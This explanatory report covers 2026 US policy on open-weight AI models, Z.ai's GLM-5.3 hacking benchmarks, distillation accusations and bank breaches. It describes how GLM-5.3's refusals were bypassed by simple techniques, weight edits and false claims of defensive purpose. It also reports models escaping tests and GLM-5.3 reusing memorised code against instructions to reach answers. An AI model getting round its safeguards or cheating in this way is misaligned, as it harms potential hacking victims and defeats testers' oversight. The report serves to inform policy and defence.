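National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. He was arguing against compulsory regulation, but his concern about speed also applies to voluntary testing that delays a release. Closed developers had already faced delays, with OpenAI postponing its latest tools while the administration finished the framework.

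If developers delayed each leading open-weight release by another 30 days, defenders would gain about a month on top of the four to seven months that AISI had estimated. They could use the time to repair flaws that closed models had already found. The gain would disappear whenever a Chinese developer published an equally good model without waiting.

The government would also learn less from testing an open-weight model that trails the frontier than from testing a new closed one. Officials may have tested closed models with the same hacking skill months before the open model is ready, and warned power grid operators and banks. They would not know how the open model behaves once somebody removes its refusals or trains it further in hacking. A useful test would have to do both, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and the developer would have to choose to act on a bad result.

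Still, nobody can retrieve weights once they are published, whereas a company can recover from a month's delay. The burden of testing therefore seems a better reason to test only the most capable open-weight models, or to keep the test short, than to exempt them all. The exemption may have made little practical difference in August. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones, so a framework limited to state-of-the-art models might not have covered them anyway.

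### Criticism of the exemption and the secrecy

Bloomberg called the exemption a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Huang and other Silicon Valley leaders responded to talk of restrictions by arguing that open-weight models help AI develop over the long term and improve its security. Both men have commercial reasons for their views. Anthropic's closed models compete with free ones, while Nvidia publishes open-weight models and sells chips that run other developers' models.

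Hoefer replied to the critics that restricting the use of Chinese models is a matter of access and government purchasing, and that officials were negotiating it separately. They had considered several measures, including limits on American companies that host Chinese models. His reply answers the complaint about China but again does not explain the exemption for American open models.

Others also objected to the secrecy, including some who oppose heavy regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmarks, but none to hide how the programme works. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the US House, called it disappointing that the White House had blocked publication of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom of information request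 for the text and argued that the agencies involved could not claim executive privilege over it.

The Cato Institute objected that outsiders would not learn which companies the framework covered, what criteria officials used, or who the trusted partners were. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relayed the worry that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Open-weight start-ups do not have their models reviewed, but they also have no part in discussions about what reviewers look for.

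A Semafor column defended the White House on the grounds that it did not yet have much to hide. The column compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and technical progress to become safe, and said it was doubtful that anyone could yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework mainly gives the government an early look at what is coming, including abilities that it could use for its own hacking and would want to keep private anyway.

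That defence works for benchmarks and test results, but it is weaker for the definition of a covered model, because publishing the definition would not teach anyone to attack a computer. Developers of open-weight models need the definition more than most. If the exemption ended at some level of skill, a company would have to know that level before publishing its weights, because a pre-release test would be meaningless afterwards.

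### The reported change of course

The exclusion may have been provisional from the start. On 5 August, a day after the White House meeting, Mitchell reported that officials had told the companies they were considering expanding the framework to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that drew partly on the Wall Street Journal, also reported that exempt open models might face review after a breakthrough in capability.

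PYMNTS then summarised a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to allow open models into the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Testing would remain voluntary, so Chinese developers and anyone who fine-tuned a published model could still ignore it.

The effect of the change would depend on what "frontier-level" means. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill, so open-weight models following that trend with a lag of four to seven months would match it between March and June 2027. If the NSA had fixed its threshold at the level of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the first open-weight model to reach it would qualify for testing before release. If "frontier-level" means as good as the best closed model at the time, the same open-weight model would probably miss the threshold, as it would have under the 2023 and 2024 commitments.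 The executive order allows a fixed threshold, but the accounts of the August framework refer to the state of the art and do not explain how officials measure it.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the White House had made the change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Two weeks later, CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico report that the White House wanted an American review of new models before British testers saw them. The request shows that officials were trying to control early access to closed models. They could not make an equivalent request about an open-weight model after its publication, because AISI can download it on the same day as CAISI.

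On 12 November, officials discussed testing again at a meeting of the task force that Trump had formed to coordinate AI policy. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, Lutnick, Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, talked about testing models before release under the June order. Participation was still voluntary, and the account mentions no expansion to open models. That omission is only weak evidence that nothing had changed, because officials could revise an unpublished framework without announcing it.

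Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders promising to investigate AI companies. From January they would also be able to demand documents from the administration, which might make the framework public.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page in which the companies voluntarily agreed to four layers of checks. The companies would monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access to systems unintentionally. An internal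 team would make sure the monitoring worked, an outside auditor would check it, and a committee of the board would review the audits and make sure the company fixed any problems.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm's summary does not distinguish between open and closed models. The promises apply to the companies, several of which publish open-weight models, so the simplest reading is that the accord covers those models too. The summary includes no commitment to test what others could do by modifying a model's weights, or to withhold a model that performs badly in tests.

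The four layers also apply only partly to open-weight models. Meta or Nvidia can monitor a model while training it, and an auditor can examine the company's pre-release tests, but neither can monitor a copy on someone else's machine. The accord's emphasis on models that hack unintentionally reflects the summer's break-ins, when developers' own models escaped from tests. It is less relevant to someone who downloads a model and deliberately uses it to break into a network.

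No Chinese developer signed, and Baker Botts observes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry. At the November meeting Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said that more private companies might join. On 3 December officials and the signatories agreed on the deadlines listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies were to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees were supposed to have met by then. None of these milestones concerns the publication of weights.

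## August to November 2026: GLM-5.3 and hacking skill added after training

On 14 August 2026, 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on tests of exploit writing. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every gain to more post-training on the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so GLM-5.3 also shows how much hacking skill further training could add to them, at least with Z.ai's resources.

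### More practice on the same base

Z.ai gave the model a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces in which to attempt tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The coding tasks resembled long software projects more than short puzzles. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was training slowly, speed it up and prove that the output was no worse. Z.ai's developers could not build enough workspaces, so they had AI agents build some. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and marked the attempts. Z.ai counted this agent's marks only if the agent accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one.

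Accounts differ on whether Z.ai meant to make the model better at hacking. The company's launch post advertised "emergent cyber capabilities", and the model card says the skill developed faster than Z.ai expected. Yet KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that co-founder Tang Jie called the model "ready for cyber defense". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* says Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The DeepLearning.AI article also says Z.ai trained the model to find flaws, but that the company did not intend its ExploitBench score to more than double. According to the article, the model improved because training rewarded it for exploiting flaws, so the training seems to have encouraged exploitation whether or not Z.ai planned the result.

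These accounts are compatible if Z.ai was surprised by how much the skill grew. Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks, and the model improved more than the company had expected, especially at writing exploits.

The rest of the training probably helped too. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3. OpenAI's researchers had found that poor time management and clumsy tool use limited gpt-oss's hacking more than a lack of security knowledge did. A developer who fixes those weaknesses to sell a better coding assistant also makes the model better at hacking, so it is hard to separate cyber fine-tunes from other models by what the developer meant to build.

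### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The table gives Z.ai's own figures. Baptista and Chen of Reuters noted on launch day that nobody had independently verified them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 36 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
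| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The model card labels Anthropic's column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but Baptista and Chen attribute the scores to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards.

GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym amounts to about ten of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran its model only once on each. The IT company noze points out in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the model was still missing from the benchmark's own leaderboard four days after launch. Scores also depend heavily on how much the testers tell the model about a flaw. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, running with the same software each time, succeeded on 3.5 per cent of tasks at the least informative of CyberGym's four levels and 17.1 per cent at the most informative.

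ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks that require working exploits against ordinary programs, the Chrome browser's V8 engine and Linux. Z.ai measured hours in tokens rather than by the clock, assuming that GLM-5.3 generates 115 tokens a second and Kimi K3 generates 40. Two hours allowed GLM-5.3 at most about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000. Kimi K3 needed six hours to produce roughly as many tokens as GLM-5.3 could in two, and it then completed 70 tasks. With roughly equal token limits, GLM-5.3 led by 105 tasks to 70, compared with 105 to 36 in the two-hour row, though its speed would still help an attacker in a hurry.

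GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models on CyberGym but fell well short of them on both exploit tests. A model can pass a CyberGym task by crashing a program. To exploit the same flaw, it usually has to find where the program keeps things in memory, gain the ability to read and alter that memory, and get past the protections that block it from running its own code. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic divide this work into two steps, turning a flaw into building blocks and combining those blocks into a complete attack. Mythos Preview's ability to do both concerned them more than its ability to find complex flaws.

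A long chain of steps also magnifies small differences in reliability. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time would complete a six-step exploit in about 26 per cent of attempts. If training raised its success rate at each step to 90 per cent, it would complete the exploit in about 53 per cent. This may be why GLM-5.3 gained 30 points over its predecessor on ExploitBench but only seven on CyberGym, where scores were already high. It could also explain why training on long programming tasks helped with exploits.

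Defenders, too, still have work to do after finding a possible flaw. CyberGym reports that models searching for unknown flaws produced 759 crashes, from which people confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. As noze observes, a model that produces more candidates gives its users more reports to check, and checking takes experts' time.

### Two weeks between launch and weights

From 14 August, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding products and programming interface. Z.ai said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the safeguards included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai gave selected partners early access and said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users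 under a "trusted access" programme.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights. He took it as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing such risks.

Z.ai also opened a public ledger of software flaws that its models and several Chinese security teams had found. When noze checked on 18 August, the ledger listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and kept the other 2,383 under embargo to give maintainers time to fix the software before the details became public. Axios describes more than 1,000 findings as critical or high in severity, while My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* describes 1,097 as medium to high. The total is a poor measure of GLM-5.3's own skill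 because one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56 per cent of the findings and university laboratories submitted hundreds more. Experts also reviewed the findings and removed duplicates.

Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 family in stages:

| Version | How people could get it | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, hosted | Z.ai's subscriptions and programming interface | 14 August | Z.ai's service |
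| GLM-5.3 Flash, 320 billion parameters | Weights to download | Second half of August | MIT |
| GLM-5.3, 753 billion parameters | Weights to download | Due around 28 August | MIT expected |
| Sensitive cyber functions | Application to Z.ai | Announced 14 August | Verified users only |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell a model with almost no conditions. According to noze, Z.ai had promised to use it again for the full GLM-5.3, but the DeepLearning.AI article said Z.ai had not yet announced a licence. The article also said Z.ai had published the weights of Flash but not yet those of the full model. Reuters and Axios describe the trusted-access tier as special access to GLM-5.3, with no separate hacking model for the public to download.

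According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

### A warning and a welcome

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August with a blog post that linked to the launch page for GLM-5.3. He warned that open-weight models whose hacking skill was at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A news article reposted by TraeAI quotes him calling the July break-in at Hugging Face "a watershed moment for cybersecurity", because it showed what a typical attacker would soon be able to do. Brockman had a commercial interest in the argument, since OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. OpenAI's own closed models had carried out the break-in, so it is better evidence of how well AI models can hack than of the danger of open weights.

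DeepLearning.AI's writers thought the alarm might be greater than the threat justified. They cited the British and American tests in July, in which Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. That was reasonable evidence at the time, but it concerned an older model, and Anthropic published much more worrying results for GLM-5.3 within six weeks.

Z.ai presented the launch as help for defenders who could not get into restricted programmes such as Anthropic's. Its Open Source Shield initiative offered to audit selected open-source projects and give their maintainers model access for defensive work. Wagner compared it to Project Glasswing, with openness treated as an advantage. Glasswing had given a head start mainly to large companies and established maintainers, so a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might reasonably prefer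 Z.ai's offer.

But defenders also had to wait. As noze noted, organisations whose code must stay on their own machines could not use GLM-5.3 until Z.ai published the weights.

*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, a later report by the security company Semgrep, found that GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on Semgrep's own flaw-detection test for about a seventh of the cost. GLM-5.3's results varied in a way Semgrep had not yet explained, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still detected more flaws. A team that checks its code every day may care more about the price than about a few points of accuracy.

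### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking yet released. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI put the model around four months behind leading American models.

Twelve days later, researchers at Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done in April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The article also reports that on Anthropic's own test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 per cent of 100 randomly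 chosen tasks, which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never done in any.

The comparison looks sound but depends on how the test was set up. Lee and Brumley had reported that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws in the best of three attempts. At a success rate of 56 in 410, three attempts at each flaw would produce fewer than 17 successes on average, even if the model never exploited the same flaw twice. Anthropic may have tested a weaker version of Mythos Preview, used different software or counted successes more strictly. The two models are still close in other figures. CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench in July, and Z.ai claimed 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3.

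Z.ai's model therefore took four to five months to catch up with Mythos Preview at building exploits, at least on this test. Anthropic's researchers had forecast in May that models this good would be widely available in six to 12 months. Epoch AI's trend, combined with AISI's estimate of the lag, had pointed to spring 2027. Closed models had improved in the meantime, and Z.ai's own table shows Mythos 5 more than 20 points ahead.

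Anthropic's researchers also worked with the models to look for flaws in current software. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer when its user visited a malicious page. In another, the researchers gave the smaller Flash model public information about two known browser flaws, and it combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in fees. A novice could spend the same time and money but might not get as far, because experts chose the targets and guided the work in these sessions.

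In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers chose the techniques, and they work for a competitor that had asked for government reviews of open models. But other testers also found that GLM-5.3 rarely hindered attackers.

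Irregular, the security company that had tested Kimi K3 in the summer, ran the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 long attack scenarios. The model refused none of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In those three, it used its initial access to reach internal services, moved between machines and repaired its tools when they failed. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about eight months before GLM-5.3. In a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

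Irregular's results also cast doubt on scores from tests of finding flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory. This would make a planted flaw easier to spot, because the altered lines differ from the remembered ones. Even when the researchers forbade the model to reproduce memorised code, it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

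CyberGym may have the same problem. Its flaws come from open-source projects and became public between 2017 and April 2025, so a model's training data may include both the flaws and their fixes. GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 per cent therefore probably overstates how well it would do on code that was not in its training data, and how much it would help an attacker who targets a company's private software. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so Z.ai's comparison did not necessarily favour its own model.

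### What it costs to remove the safeguards

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models in the American economy. Its foreword says an American developer had found GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, which matches Anthropic's post of 29 September. It also says NIST had identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, which matches CAISI's assessment. The foreword adds that anyone can remove the model's safeguards "for a few thousand dollars in compute".

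The foreword gives no source for that figure, which most likely comes from Anthropic's experiment. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to weaken the model's refusals, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

A few thousand dollars is far more than the cents or tens of dollars researchers had spent removing refusals from smaller models, but GLM-5.3 is very large. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights take up about 753 gigabytes and fill ten data-centre processors, each of which could hold all of gpt-oss-120b. Renting that hardware would account for much of the cost. Running the model can cost less if the user accepts slow responses. According to noze, one program runs the equally large GLM-5.2 on about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the weights from disk as needed.

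An attacker who wants help with hacking may not have to spend the sum given in the foreword. GLM-5.3 did not refuse in Irregular's scenarios, and Anthropic's simple techniques worked on the model as Z.ai released it. The sum matters more for requests that GLM-5.3 does refuse, but only one person has to spend it if they share the altered model. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online after the release.

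### What a two-week delay can achieve

Z.ai's two-week delay added about an eighth to the four-month head start that CAISI estimated closed models already gave defenders. The hosted model was on sale throughout, so the delay only kept people from running private copies without Z.ai's filters. Even that protection was incomplete, because during the delay Z.ai published the weights of Flash, the model that produced Anthropic's $20.40 exploit.

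Two weeks was also too short to fix most of the flaws in the ledger. On 18 August, with ten days to go, Z.ai had disclosed about 2 per cent of the findings. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could search the same open-source projects and might find the same flaws before the maintainers fixed them. By contrast, Anthropic's partners had months to work with Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

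It is harder to judge whether the delay improved the safeguards, because nobody has published a comparison of the 14 August model with the weights Z.ai released. Even if two weeks of hardening helped, the released safeguards were still easy to bypass.

A pause before publication is most useful when the developer might act on what the tests show. Z.ai could have postponed the weights again, kept the full model on its servers or published a version with less training in exploits. But it announced the length of the delay before it had finished its assessments and apparently kept to the schedule. Even a fixed two-week delay can help a partner that runs an online service, because one fix on its servers protects every customer. People who have to install updates themselves, such as staff at a small hospital, would need much longer.

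## 2026: how open models spread and who used them in attacks and defence

A download site can count how many people download the weights of GLM-5.3, but neither the site nor Z.ai can track the copies after that. Most known copies are in ordinary products such as coding tools and customer support, though investigators have found traces of a few in the records of computer break-ins. Because of this limited tracking, it is easier to give examples of either use than to measure how common it is.

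### From a download to a product with another name

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can upload them to another site, and the MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2 allows this. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal for more American open releases from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples of companies that can run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. These hosts compete to sell an identical model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. If one host bans a customer, the customer can buy the same model from another.

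People with less hardware can use compressed versions. Developers usually train a model with 16 bits per parameter, and rounding the parameters to less precise numbers saves space but makes the model somewhat less accurate. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b compressed to about 4.5 bits per parameter. At four bits, GLM-5.3 would take up about 377 gigabytes and the smaller Flash model about 160. Neither would fit on an ordinary laptop, but a small company could afford the hardware for Flash.

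Compressing a model produces a new file with a new cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The food delivery company DoorDash checks the hashes of the models it uses, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). A matching hash shows that the company has the file it meant to get, but not which model somebody compressed or fine-tuned to make that file.

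Derived models are even harder to trace when they are renamed. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then the country's largest model, with partial funding from a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese lab Abeja and the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, started from Alibaba's Qwen.

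Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding program Cursor, built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot AI had published. According to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026), Anysphere disclosed this only after releasing Composer 2. A company that paid for Cursor could therefore have used a Chinese-derived model on its code without seeing Moonshot AI's name on any contract. Outsiders had been able to check the origin of Rakuten's model themselves, but they could not do so with Composer 2 because it is proprietary.

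Customers use Composer 2 through Cursor, so Anysphere can screen their requests and close their accounts. A company that builds a closed product from open weights can thus restore controls that the original developer gave up, but only for its own product. Anyone can still download Kimi K2.5 and run it without those controls.

Anysphere can withdraw Composer 2, though Moonshot AI cannot. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". To replace the base model, Anysphere would have to train a different one for coding and repeat the testing.

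### How much people use open models

The committees had been examining Airbnb and Anysphere since April and added DoorDash in July. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb told the committees it had built Alibaba's models into its customer support, and DoorDash had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses of Chinese models.

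The companies told the committees they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb said that proprietary models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open-weight ones. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token through a programming interface, but Uren notes that they did not calculate the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own machines. Investigators picked out the three companies, so their answers don't show how common the practice is.

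Most public data on adoption comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose and records how many tokens each model handles. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, reports a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that covered 100 trillion tokens. AI Central's *The Undercut* repeats figures that the broadcaster CNBC published in July 2026. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, give a later figure.

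| Period | Models counted | Traffic on OpenRouter | Share of tokens | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open-source | Worldwide | 1.2% | Shah |
| 2025 | Chinese open-source | Worldwide | 13% on average, nearly 30% at its highest | Shah |
| February to June 2026 | Chinese | Business customers | 30% to 46% | AI Central |
| Summer 2026 | Chinese, mostly open-weight | Worldwide | Close to 60% | Rogin and Frankel |
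| August 2026 | Open-weight, mostly Chinese | Requests from the United States | 60% | Uren |

The growth is too large to result from changing definitions, but the rows do not form a single series. One of the two figures of about 60 per cent is Chinese models' share of all traffic, and the other is open-weight models' share of American traffic.

None of the figures is a share of all AI use, although some headlines presented them that way. People use OpenRouter to switch between models, often to save money, and AI Central reports that programming accounts for more than half of OpenRouter's traffic. The data exclude businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also exclude businesses that run open-weight models on their own machines, which send no requests through OpenRouter and pay nobody per token. The House report warned that figures from such services could "drastically understate"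 the use of Chinese open-weight models because they miss this self-hosted use. Leaving out direct sales of closed models has the opposite effect, overstating the share of open-weight models, and there is no good estimate of the size of either gap.

Private use can be extensive. By August 2025 the Singaporean bank OCBC had built around 30 internal tools on open models, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. The models included Google's Gemma for summarising documents, Qwen for writing code and DeepSeek for analysing market trends. The table omits any of this work that the bank runs on its own computers.

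### Distillation from closed models

These models may have gained some of their skill from closed ones through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The new model can learn some of the closed model's ability this way, but it doesn't come with the filters that run on the closed model's servers. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, people whom the closed model's maker would have turned away can use that ability.

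In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the agency responsible for defending American civilian networks, accused six Chinese developers of distilling American companies' AI models on a vast scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory is about how the companies trained their models, not about attacks that people carried out with them.

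According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and the Chinese government probably knew. American developers do not sell to customers in China, so the companies bought access through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and spread their requests over many suppliers so no single supplier would see the pattern. When a supplier blocked one route, their software switched to another. Identity checks and account bans, which are supposed to distinguish closed models from open ones, had evidently not stopped well-organised customers.

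The advisory's dates for DeepSeek seem inconsistent. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled several American models to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 itself came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models to train later versions of R1 and V3, but the agencies don't say so in the advisory.

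The agencies make a more specific claim about Kimi K3, which is that Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and suspended it from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left little time to collect answers and train on them, though the last stages of training can be short. The list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, which anyone can run and copy from without an account.

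Z.ai had already faced a similar accusation in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. According to the September advisory, Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

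Albergotti (2026) writes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that American AI companies regard models made this way as "essentially stolen goods". The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to the covert access, the breach of the sellers' terms and the scale. They call such distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. But copying answers is unlikely to account for all of GLM-5.3's hacking skill. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for the model more than 13 points above those CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and a model trained only to imitate those two would not normally beat both by so much. The difference more likely comes from practice on tasks that a computer can mark, which Z.ai used.

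The skills that the agencies list for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI include legal work, mathematics, software engineering and acting as an agent, but neither list includes hacking. The closed models' filters may have made exploits harder to collect than other kinds of answer. Even so, learning from Claude how to plan a long coding task and use tools also helps a model with hacking.

The agencies advise American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could spoil a competitor's training data without alerting the competitor. Honest customers who were wrongly suspected could also get worse answers without knowing why.

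### Talk on criminal forums

About a week after GLM-5.2 was released, hackers on Russian-language forums began discussing how easily they could get it to help them. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint described the discussions to Axios, which also saw screenshots. Some users had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Others found that they only had to claim they were protecting a company. This is consistent with CAISI's later tests, in which GLM-5.2 did not refuse exploit tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

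Criminals already buy chatbots that other criminals have set up for fraud and malware, along with jailbreaks and stolen access to closed models. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could now make their own chatbots by downloading GLM-5.2. That would save them money and free them from relying on a supplier who might cheat them or talk to the police, but it would not necessarily let them do anything new.

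Forum posts are evidence of interest and of weak refusals, but a person who boasts about a jailbreak may never break into anything. Baker thought that many of the AI-made exploits and malware then in circulation were not very good. He said few people had the skill to scale up their attacks with language models as much as they wanted.

### The South Korean bank breaches

A campaign against South Korean banks between late September and early October gave much firmer evidence. Shinhan Bank said the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers had leaked. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 people affected and Hana Bank reported 89. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* gives a figure of 40,000 for the smaller Yegaram Savings Bank, and Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* puts the total at more than 68,000.

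Reports differ on how many institutions the attacker reached, partly because they count different things. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) lists five that reported data breaches and two more, Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, that detected attempts but had not confirmed a leak. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters report, counts at least nine that had disclosed attacks or that local media had named as targets.

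The attacker seems to have avoided the banks' core systems. They entered one bank through a service that let loan brokers check the progress of applications, and another through a system that supported employees' work on mobile phones. Both systems were on the edge of the banks' networks, and experts told the Korea Times that security was weaker there.

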